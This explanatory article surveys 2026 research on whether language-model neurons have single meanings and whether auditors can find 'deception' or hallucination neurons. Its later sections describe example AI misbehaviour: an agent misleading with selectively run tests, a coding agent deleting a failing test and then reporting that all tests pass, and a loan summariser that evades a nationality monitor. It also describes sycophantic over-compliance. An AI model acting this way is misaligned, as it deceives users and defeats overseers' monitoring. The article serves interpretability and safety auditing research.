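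Researchers always accepted that some neurons might have a single meaning. *Curve Detectors*, a study from the InceptionV1 project, examined neurons that respond to curves and concluded that they weren't polysemantic, meaning they didn't respond to several unrelated things. The study sorted example images by how strongly they activated the neurons and found that weak activations came from edges and angles. Responding to these is a natural extension of detecting curves. Any unrelated second function would have to be rare. But neurons like these seemed to be the exception, especially in deeper layers, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of units from the network's activations.

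The case against neurons was weaker than it seemed. The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit were each a single example. The two scores from 2023 depended on the raters and tools of the time as well as on the neurons. When a labeller can't think of a hypothesis, the neuron may have no simple meaning or the labeller may have missed its meaning, and a score of zero doesn't distinguish between the two.

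### Cammarata's second look

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata re-examined this evidence, some of which he had helped produce. He now thinks that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern language models are legible.

He started with the cat-and-car neuron and asked what single thing its images might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears in the pointed face of a cat and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate the neuron, and that round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to the images that activate it.

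It is easy to find something that cats and cars share after the fact, so the V-shape label should be judged mainly by how well it predicts the neuron's response to other images. The responses to flames and pool tables are good evidence for the label, and they contradict the earlier report that only cats and cars activate the neuron, but they are selected examples. To show that "V shape" is a good label, someone would have to present many V shapes that are neither animals nor vehicles, and measure how many activate the neuron and how strongly. Head Topics also reports a revision of 30 October, in which the neuron still detects cats and cars and the V shape is the feature they share. That is a more modest claim than saying the neuron was a V-shape detector all along.

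(The better label also has a cost. Someone who searches a catalogue for "car" will no longer find this neuron, even though it still responds to cars.)

Cammarata says that the dog neurons that seemed to store a car feature did not store it, because no later neuron recovers the feature from their combined activity. He knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require. If he is right, the field loses its main example of superposition in a real image network. Superposition could still occur elsewhere, and a language model has far more concepts to store.

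He proposes that most of what looks like polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalisation. As training goes on, a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to related things, then to things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training could easily call it polysemantic.

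thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, a long review of the essay and the reactions to it, quotes another example. A neuron in a frontier language model fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of seemingly random characters. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali gave "pr" again.

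How a neuron's meanings are related matters more to an auditor than how many it has. Under superposition, a neuron labelled "tax law" might also fire for nerve agents, and the auditor would have no way to predict this. Under recursive generalisation, the neuron's other meanings are similar to the one she knows about, so even an incomplete label roughly indicates what they are. But meanings that are similar for the network may not be similar for her. The "pr" neuron groups text by spelling, across languages and encodings, while an auditor usually cares about subject matter. Even if a single rule describes it neatly, a neuron that fires for "prison", "protein" and "pretend" is about as useful to her as one that fires at random.

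The best evidence in the essay is probably an experiment in which Cammarata retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same, but made architectural changes of a kind since adopted to help deep networks learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the new version are easy to interpret. Since the number of neurons hadn't changed, a shortage of neurons can't have made the original layer so hard to interpret.

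He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered coarser concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for particular cars. If networks packed unrelated concepts together when they ran out of neurons, the smallest versions should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with superposition as the main explanation, at least for this network. The weak point is that he judged which neurons were "easily interpretable" himself, after spending thousands of hours with the model, and he is arguing for a conclusion.

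### From 1.7% to 90%

In the essay's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do one main job, though many of these also do minor, related ones. About 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He says that Kimi K3, a much larger open model, gives similar results.

thezvi warns that the 90% and the 1.7% from 2023 aren't a like-for-like comparison, so they don't show that interpretability improved fifty-fold. GPT-2 XL is a much older and smaller model than Qwen3-32B. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote the labels, and a neuron counted as interpretable if its label scored well enough on an automatic measure. The 2026 audit used better tools and tested whether a pole had one main job. A neuron with one job that a weak labeller describes badly would fail the 2023 test but pass the 2026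 one.

The 2026 figure also counts poles. If 90% of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles are clean in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons. Even these neurons may have two meanings each, one per pole. (This hardly matters for GPT-2 XL, whose neurons have no gate and barely go below zero.)

The Hindustan Times article provides a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata re-examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% have just one main meaning. Sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, so most of the rise from 1.7% is not due to the change of model. It must come from better tools, a more generous standard, or both. Separating these would require scoring the new labels with the 2023 measure, which would be well worth doing.

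Cammarata acknowledges in a note that the headline figure is imprecise. The share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation one counts, the depth of the layer and what one views as "one thing". For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* fires weakly for stories about other voyages and for steam engines of the period, and a neuron for Donald Trump fires weakly for MAGA hats and for people connected to him. Each could be counted as having one job or several. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations. He kept a headline figure partly because early reviewers wanted one, and he asks readers to treat it as a rough guide.

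Some neurons appear to have more than one meaning only because of faults in the tools used to study them. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated meanings because it often fired just before the word "boat", and the tool analysed only the preceding text. Cammarata says that when he examines such cases in depth, he almost always finds this kind of explanation.

Neel Nanda thinks the essay's argument depends too much on a loose definition of a single-meaning neuron, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

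One neuron in the essay, as thezvi quotes it, tracks the sense of righteousness someone feels when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative. That may be one meaning, but a description that long can cover many inputs that a shorter label couldn't, and with enough words almost any collection of inputs can be described. The claim that neurons have one meaning therefore becomes easier to satisfy, and less informative, as the permitted descriptions get longer. The remedy is to set a fixed length for the description and test how well it predicts the neuron's response to new text.

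Cammarata anticipates this objection, arguing that what counts as one thing matters little in interpretability and that why things share a neuron matters more. That seems right for an auditor looking for leads. If a neuron labelled "nerve agents" also responds weakly to pesticides, which are chemically related, she can follow that up in a few minutes. But such a loose definition of one meaning isn't acceptable for a developer who uses the same neuron as a running detector. Gardeners ask about pesticides far more often than anyone asks about nerve agents, so the detector would raise many false alarms.

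By its own description, the essay is informal and a working hypothesis. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, points out in the Head Topics piece that it hasn't been peer reviewed. Goodfire also sells interpretability, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK. The findings may still be right, but the most favourable numbers about neurons come from people with a stake in them, so the methods of the longer paper that followed in November matter more than usual.

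### Defining meaning by what a neuron does

Tigges and colleagues agree that whether a neuron looks polysemantic can depend on what one chooses to call a single concept. So they sort a neuron's activity by its function and treat the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary.

Each time a neuron fires, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and they call this a subcircuit. They then group a neuron's subcircuits into clusters, or modes. Two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron plays the same part in both, however similar or different the texts look. Most neurons in their study have either one mode or one that far outweighs the rest in its effect on the model. Neurons with several modes have only a few.

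This partly answers Nanda, since it replaces a judgement about words with a measurement. But it also changes the question, because a neuron with one mode does one thing for the rest of the network, yet a person may not be able to recognise that thing from a short label. Some neurons are also, in the paper's words, "genuinely polysemantic". One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for "Tornado", which an auditor might not find in a page of top examples.

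The model they study, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Its MLP neurons are grouped into experts, and a router chooses a few experts to use for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts to zero on each pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons affect the model's predictions mainly when they fire strongly, roughly in the most positive or most negative 3% of their range.

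This helps the case for labels, which people usually write from strong activations. If weak activations hardly matter, it is less of a problem that nobody can describe them. But loss is an average over ordinary text. Suppose some behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and depends on weak activations. Removing them could destroy the behaviour while changing the average loss too little to measure. So the result supports ignoring weak activations when studying the model's usual behaviour, but much less so when looking for rare behaviour, as safety auditors often do.

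Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a description of each, and they tested the descriptions in several ways.

- A second model, given only the description, predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had guessed from the description. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
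- A model used the description to write new text, and the text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the most informative of these figures because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network gets from the neuron. It also means that about a quarter of the recoverable effect is missing from the description, even for strong activations. The 95% is weaker evidence because random text seldom resembles the text that activates a neuron, so even a description that is much too broad can score well. Near misses would be a harder test and more useful to an auditor.

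Other groups have reached both more and less favourable results. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, so a similarly small number of neurons can account for a behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of subject–verb agreement (the model's choice between "is" and "are"), where circuits of neurons are about as small and as faithful to the model as circuits of learned features.

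*Sparse Transformer* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the idea that each neuron already has one meaning. It scored automatic explanations of 100 neurons by how accurately they classified text, with 0.5 as chance. The explanations scored 0.565 in an ordinary dense model and 0.866 in the paper's sparse model, which lets only the strongest few activations through. Making the dense model as wide as the sparse one raised its score only to 0.667, so the improvement came mainly from sparsity rather than extra neurons.

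One team gets 95% and another 56.5%, but they used different tests, models, neurons and labellers. An automatic labeller may have missed meanings that Goodfire's agents would have found by running experiments. Both results fit Cammarata's view that architecture has a large effect on how legible neurons are. An auditor can't assume that the model she is auditing resembles the one Goodfire studied.

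### How many neurons are at work at once

The loss figure comes from a single model, which prompted a follow-up. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reported the same kind of measurement for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It is an unreviewed LessWrong post, its authors' first, so its numbers need more caution than those of a published paper.

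The study allows loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token to stay within that limit. In every family of dense models, the share of neurons kept falls as the models get larger. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grows 36-fold over the same range, so the number kept on each token still rises steeply.

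| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Larger models therefore have a smaller share of their neurons active on a given token, but a larger number. The share helps show whether neurons are selective. The number matters more to an auditor who wants to know what a model is doing on a particular token, because she would have to read a label for each active neuron. It is also relevant to Nanda's worry about neurons whose meaning depends on which others fire with them, since the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons.

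Part of the rise may come from how the test works. Larger models have a lower loss, so a limit of 2.9% of that loss is stricter in absolute terms. This could explain some of the smaller increases, but probably not a twenty-fold one.

When Goodfire removed activations from the mixture-of-experts model, it left alone a "shared expert" that is active on every token. inneratom-ai calculates that, with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% implied by the headline figure. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowers this to 12%, which is still sparse, though less strikingly so.

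The router decides which tokens each expert sees, so an expert's neurons may also look selective only because the router has already sorted the tokens. To test this in two models, the study grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method that doesn't use the router. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent selectivity in those two models comes from the sorting. The study didn't run this check on the model that Goodfire used. It reports that this model's router depends much less on what the token is, so the result may not carry over.

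Despite its title, the post doesn't test whether neurons have one meaning. Every neuron could have one clear meaning, and a model could still need 286,000 of them per token. If the numbers hold up, the results so far show that neurons with one meaning wouldn't make a large model easy to read. The authors plan a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

### What a neuron writes

In Part 1 of *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap look at what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas all the evidence so far concerns what makes neurons fire or how they fit into circuits. A neuron's output vector is fixed, so a neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have a consistent effect. For example, one neuron writes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author. It is polysemantic by the usual definition, but it makes the same contribution in both cases.

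The researchers read output vectors with the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector into the words it makes more likely. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving a neuron's output to another layer. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

The 1% is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it includes only cases where a neuron helps with unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that helps with one concept in one passage and an unrelated concept in another wouldn't count. So the 1% doesn't contradict Cammarata's estimate that about 7% of poles have two jobs, and it can't confirm his 90% figure either. It does suggest that when a neuron acts, it usually makes one kind of contribution.

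The "John" neuron also shows that knowing a neuron's output is not always enough for an audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is drawing on knowledge of hacking tools. Even if she sees that the neuron is active and knows exactly what it outputs, she can't tell whether the model is representing the password cracker John the Ripper or the apostle John without looking at the other active neurons or the prompt.

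Shone and Dunlap also find that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an auditor doesn't need a new dictionary for each one. They report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. So if an auditor switches off a neuron that seems to carry a piece of hazardous knowledge and the model's answers don't change, the label may still be correct, because the other neurons may have been enough to produce the answer.

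### What an auditor may assume

An auditor working with a recent open language model can start by assuming that a strongly firing neuron is serving one of a few functions, and that a careful description will usually cover the main one. In 2023 that assumption would probably have been wrong. Goodfire's figures are the most favourable, but the results from Arora and colleagues and from Shone and Dunlap support the same conclusion, and neither depends on Goodfire's definition of one meaning. This evidence is enough to justify searching neurons for leads.

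An auditor shouldn't assume that a neuron she plans to rely on has only one meaning. Its description may leave out a rare meaning or what the neuron does at low activations. Before she uses a neuron as a detector, she should sample passages from its whole range of activity, including inputs close to the label that don't match it, and examine its output vector as well as the text that activates it. Checking a handful of neurons this way is feasible. The results on GPT-2 XL and on the dense baseline in *Sparse Transformer* are also a reason to repeat the general check on each new model before trusting its catalogue of labels.

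An auditor who wants to claim that a model is doing nothing dangerous needs some reason to think that this is also true of the neurons without one clear meaning. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons on each token. If Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B also held for this model, 2–4% of those neurons, or about 5,700 to 11,400, would not be understood, and roughly another 20,000 would have two functions. The true numbers could be lower, since strongly active neurons tend to be better understood.

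## Whether deception can be the label of a unit

Even if most neurons have one clear meaning and their labels are accurate, an auditor who searches the catalogue for "deception" still has to know what the neurons she finds are responding to. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a Hyperdimensional essay about Cammarata's findings, expresses the hope that developers could one day turn down the parts of a model that cheat or deceive, although its author stresses that interpretability is very far from this. It would require some part of the model whose job is to deceive, just as some neurons in image networks detect stairways. Deception is harder to label than a stairway because whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes and wants, which the text may not reveal.

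### What a "deception" neuron might track

A neuron with this label could be tracking any of four things:

- Deception as a topic. The neuron fires on text about lies, fraud or disguises, whoever is speaking and for whatever purpose.
- Someone else's deception. The neuron fires when the model works out that a person or character is lying, even if the text never mentions lying.
- The model's own intent to mislead. The neuron fires when the model is trying to give someone a false belief.
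- A step in producing a lie. The neuron does part of the work, such as holding back the true answer or supplying a plausible false one.

An auditor mostly cares whether the model itself intends to deceive. Four cases show how easily a unit labelled "deception" could track something else. In the first, a novelist asks for a scene and the model writes a villain who gives the police a false alibi. In the second, a user tells the model to play a dishonest car dealer and then haggles with it. In the third, the model accurately summarises a fraud trial. In the fourth, a user asks whether some new code works. The model has run only the tests it expected to pass, and it replies "Every test I ran passed", wanting the user to conclude that the code works.

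| Case | Deception as a topic | Someone else's deception | The model's intent to mislead | A step in producing a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist's villain | Yes | Yes | No | Probably |
| Role-played car dealer | Probably | Perhaps | Disputed | Probably |
| Summary of a fraud trial | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Every test I ran passed" | Not necessarily | No | Yes | No false statement to produce |

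A neuron for the topic of deception would fire on the villain and the fraud trial, even though the model deceives nobody in those cases. It could easily miss the answer about the tests, where the model does deceive. Yet labelling from text finds this kind of neuron most readily, because words like "fraud" and "alibi" appear in the text. A neuron that detects other people's lies is more sophisticated, and a model that deals with scammers needs something like it, but it also fires during honest work.

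A neuron that carries out one step of lying, such as inventing a plausible falsehood, could also be used when the model writes fiction or the wrong options for a multiple-choice quiz. An auditor couldn't tell from the neuron's activity alone which of these the model was doing.

### Why good examples are hard to collect

Someone has to sort inputs by whether they contain a concept in order to label a neuron with it or test that label. The statement "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is a mistake if the model that wrote it has learned the wrong capital, but may be a lie if the model has learned that the capital is Canberra. The text is identical in both cases, so nobody can sort them by reading it.

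Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to detecting deception by any method is that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to test whether a detector picks out strategic deception. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes mistakes and falsehoods that the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe. Most of the work they discuss uses trained probes, but testing a neuron label requires the same examples.

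Some apparently deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner thinks it needs the toilet. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on what she expects her opponent to believe. Smith and colleagues suspect that a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is more like the dog. A labeller who used this model's wrong answers as examples of deception might label a neuron "deception" when it actually detects the name Alice.

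In a less obvious case, a model summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decision. Training rewards the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learns to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which gets past the monitor. It might be planning to fool the monitor, or it might have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, because the training task is so narrow, but they say that finding out would take further investigation.

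Role-play causes a different problem. Language models are usually reluctant to deceive, so researchers often give them a fictional reason to. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for model honesty, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which contradicts the facts in the prompt, so MASK would count the answer as dishonest. But Gemini also narrated the agent snapping to attention and holding the president's gaze, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. It rarely guessed this for prompts from real applications. (They acknowledge that a question like this may itself make the model notice that a scenario is artificial.)

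If a labeller took deceptive examples from role-play and honest ones from ordinary conversations, a neuron that responds to fiction could score very well as a "deception" neuron. So could one that responds to prompts that look like tests. Adding role-play examples in which characters tell the truth would rule out most neurons of that kind, but it wouldn't separate a neuron that tracks the character's intent from one that tracks the model's own.

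Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, and it then claimed to be Qwen. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim, which was not the case when they instructed it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They concluded that the original prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, the claim was honest and belongs with the honest examples in the sample set, though a labeller would probably have filed it under deception.

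A model can give a wrong answer on purpose without being deceptive. When a user claimed that the right answer to a multiple-choice question would help him build a weapon, Google's Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to frustrate him.

### Ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues consider known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes, as a simpler target than deception. These are easier to elicit, and the researchers argue that a detector for them would also catch strategic deception, since deceiving requires the ability to state known falsehoods. The answer about the tests is a counterexample, because every word of it is true. They also suggest questioning the model afterwards, which would help here. If the user asks which tests it skipped, the model has to admit it, evade the question or say something false. But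 whether a statement is a known falsehood still depends on the model's beliefs, so this target doesn't avoid the problem with the Qwen example.

Another approach sorts passages using the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A passage is easy to label as deceptive if the model writes that it intends to hide something from the user. But every deceptive example would then contain a statement of deceptive intent, and few of the honest ones would. A neuron that responds only to the topic of hiding things could therefore get an almost perfect score as a deception neuron. If the model deceived someone without stating its intent, the labeller would put that passage among the honest ones. A neuron that fired on it would be marked wrong, even though these are the cases the labeller most needs to find.

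Researchers can also try to give a model a known belief by training it on many invented documents in which the belief is true. They then need to check that the model holds the belief, which Smith and colleagues point out is about as hard as it was before. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about agents, which take actions as well as produce text. If a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, the deletion is evidence of what it knew, although a habit rewarded in training could produce the same behaviour.

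An auditor could also keep the model's words fixed and vary what it knows. In the new-code example, she could vary whether she tells the model that the skipped tests pass or fail, and whether she tells it that the user has seen the full results. The reply "Every test I ran passed" could appear in all four versions, but it would mislead the user only if the skipped tests fail and he hasn't seen the results. A neuron that fires only in that version is a much better candidate for intent than one that fires on stories about fraud. It might still represent only that the user is missing bad news, so she should also try a version in which the model then tells him. This takes a lot of work for one neuron and one kind of deception, and it assumes that the model believes what she tells it.

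Labelling neurons with a ready-made collection of passages is much easier. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for "hate" neurons in GPT-2 large, a smaller version of GPT-2 XL. They took 2,000 Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as hateful, averaged the model's internal representations of them, and fed this average back into the model. They then switched neurons off one at a time and ranked them by how much this changed the probabilities of words on a list chosen to represent the concept. This finds neurons that affect the vocabulary of hate. But they didn't contrast the average with inoffensive comments, so it also reflects whatever else Wikipedia comments have in common. The same procedure applied to deception, with passages about lying and words like "trick" and "fake", would probably find neurons for the topic of deception.

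### Dangers that nobody has named

Better examples of deception would not help an auditor find a danger that isn't on the labeller's list. A catalogue built from a fixed list would give each neuron the nearest label on that list, as Network Dissection does. Before anyone had seen the loan model, an auditor would probably not have thought to add a category for harsher descriptions of some nationalities that get past a monitor. A neuron involved in this behaviour might be labelled "critical language", which would be accurate but would give the auditor no reason to investigate it further.

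Methods in which a language model writes the labels only partly avoid the limits of the fixed list. The labelling model has to detect the pattern and describe it, and the auditor still has to think of searching for the words it used. She can look beyond the concepts she thought of by starting from odd behaviour and checking which neurons are active during it, or by examining neurons whose labels predict their activity poorly. Both methods can produce leads, but neither would justify saying that the model has no dangerous trait outside her categories.

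### Whether deceptions have anything in common inside the model

Even perfect examples would be of little use if each kind of deception worked differently inside the model. A single neuron can detect deception in general only if the same internal process occurs whenever the model deceives. In the easiest case Smith and colleagues describe, a particular feature must activate every time. A by-product of deception would also work, such as a feature that distinguishes true statements from false ones, whoever makes them. But they expect reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little in common.

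They also describe how a system can show a regular behaviour without having a part dedicated to it. A chess program may play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, often enough that opponents can learn to expect them. Yet nothing inside the program may represent a discovered attack, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. Smith and colleagues don't think that language models work in quite this way, and the example shows only that such a case is possible. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, notes on an interview with the Goodfire researcher Lee Sharkey, makes a related distinction between finding a function, such as deception, and finding a direction in a network's input.

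Cammarata partly agrees. In the passages that thezvi quotes, he calls deception a useful first frame, but thinks the building blocks of deceptive behaviour probably have a finer structure that matters for safety and that researchers will discover only by looking. He also thinks understanding a whole network may be easier than picking out the one concept an auditor cares about, because explanations constrain each other like answers in a crossword. Each neuron that researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing.

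For the new code, the finer parts might include one neuron for skipped tests, another for what the user has and hasn't seen, and a third for reassuring someone. None would be labelled "deception". If Cammarata is right, an auditor would do better to trace how the model arrived at its answer than to search for that word. This seems plausible, but it remains a prediction because nobody has a complete map of a large language model.

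His picture also makes Nanda's objection in Hindustan Times about the pointed-object and sock neurons more pressing. If deception consists of finer parts, it will normally appear through combinations of neurons that each look harmless. Suppose a model gives whichever of two answers scores higher, and the honest answer scores 5 while the misleading one scores 3.5. Two neurons each add 1 to the misleading answer's score when active. If only one is active, the score rises to 4.5 and the model still gives the honest answer, but if both are active, it rises to 5.5 and the model misleads the user, which neither neuron's label would show.

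If the auditor has seen the misleading answer, she can find this combination by experiment, since switching off either neuron brings back the honest answer. This is harder if the neurons are redundant. If a third neuron also contributes 1, the misleading answer has 6.5, and the model still gives it when she switches off any one of the three, so each looks irrelevant when she tests it alone. To bring back the honest answer, she has to switch off two at once, and even GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons.

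A full map could reveal such combinations only if it recorded how neurons' outputs add up and which later neurons respond to them. A list of labels, however accurate, doesn't include this information, but tracing subcircuits, as Tigges and colleagues do, starts to provide it.

### The case of hallucination neurons

Nobody has good enough examples of deception to run a clean test of deception neurons, but researchers have run a similar test on hallucination, in which a model states something plausible but false. Hallucination is easier to study because researchers can check the output against a reference answer without determining what the model intended.

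Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that a very small number of neurons predict when a model will hallucinate. They sampled answers to trivia questions and sorted them into correct and incorrect. For each answer, they measured how much every neuron contributed to its layer:

contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of the layer's total output

They then trained a classifier to use these contributions to tell the two groups of answers apart. The classifier gives each neuron a weight, and its training includes a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons, because higher contributions from them were associated with hallucination. H-Neurons made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in a model.

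In six models, classifiers that used the H-Neurons had an accuracy of about 70–84% on trivia questions, compared with 56–68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The H-Neurons also did better on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine. The one exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the H-Neurons scored 43.1% on questions about invented things and random neurons scored 50.6%.

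Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, repeat misleading information from the prompt and abandon a correct answer when the user objected. The effect wasn't perfectly steady, but the researchers concluded that the neurons represent over-compliance, a tendency to give people what they ask for at the expense of the truth.

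The label changed once someone tested what the neurons do. Gao and colleagues found them using correct and incorrect answers, so "hallucination" was the natural name. If they had started from conversations in which a model flatters its user, they might have found some of the same neurons and called them sycophancy neurons. An auditor searching for neurons involved in caving in to users could easily overlook one labelled "hallucination".

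The following September, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, using two models with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions where all ten were right or all ten were wrong. This gives cleaner examples but probably also makes classification easier.

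The detection result was replicated. In Gemma 3, the classifiers used nine of 348,160 neurons for trivia questions, eight for biomedical questions and four for questions from web searches. Their AUCs were 0.81, 0.97 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. Cavus and colleagues say that they exceeded the original detection results, but they compare their AUCs with the original paper's accuracies, which are on a different scale, so their figures don't show that detection works better than before.

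They then asked whether these neurons are special. Of the 22 neurons the classifier selected in the runs they examined, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. At a correlation of 0.7, one neuron's activity accounts for about half the variation in the other's.

The classifier's penalty explains how it can choose one neuron and ignore another that is nearly the same. Suppose neurons A and B always rise and fall together, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on the pair. The penalty that Gao and colleagues used adds up the sizes of the weights, whereas a common alternative adds up their squares:

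| Weights on A and B | Sum of sizes | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |

When neurons A and B carry the same information, penalising the sum of squared weights spreads the weight across both, but penalising the sum of their absolute sizes gives no reason to spread it. In practice, a chance detail of the training data can then decide which neuron gets all the weight. If A gets it, the catalogue would list A but not B as a hallucination neuron.

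The other checks fit this explanation. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifier on resampled data, the resulting sets of neurons had an average overlap (IoU) between 0.45 and 0.69. When they switched to the squared penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top choices. The sets of neurons for biomedical and web questions did not overlap, yet a classifier trained on either kind of question did better than chance on the other.

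This matters little to someone who only wants a detector, because she can monitor any of several equivalent neurons. It is a bigger problem for someone who uses a catalogue to find where a behaviour comes from. If she sees nine hallucination neurons, she would be wrong to conclude that the rest of the network has nothing to do with hallucination.

The replication provides only weak evidence that the selected neurons cause hallucinations. Switching off the nine trivia neurons in Gemma 3 lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, which is more than half as large a drop. Cavus and colleagues report that the drop from switching off the trivia neurons was statistically significant, but they tested it against the original model, not the random control.

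It is also odd that switching these neurons off lowered accuracy. If they cause hallucinations, switching them off should make the model right more often, or at least make it admit ignorance more often. The scoring counted explicit refusals to answer as incorrect, so extra caution could explain the drop. But doubling the neurons' activity also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. The neurons are evidently useful for predicting hallucination, but on these numbers, adjusting their activity doesn't control it.

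### Finding neurons that matter

A neuron can fire whenever a behaviour occurs without contributing to it. To find out whether a neuron matters, researchers have to change it and see how the model's behaviour changes. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithfulness to Refusal* to compare seven ways of choosing important neurons. They use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to mean any row of a weight matrix that produces one number, including rows in the attention blocks.

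Several of the methods rank rows by simple properties, such as their average activity. Wanda, a method from research on shrinking models, combines the size of a row's weights with the typical size of its inputs. Two others trace the model's output back to its causes. Integrated gradients estimates how the output would change along a path from a neutral starting point to the real input. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides credit for the output among earlier parts of the network, working backward one layer at a time.

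Eswar and colleagues removed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important. If a method is right about which rows don't matter, the model should still work reasonably well. They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also checked how closely a ranking from eight text samples matched one from 128. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

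| Method | Match between rankings (1 is perfect) | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Both tracing methods combined | 0.945 | 66 |

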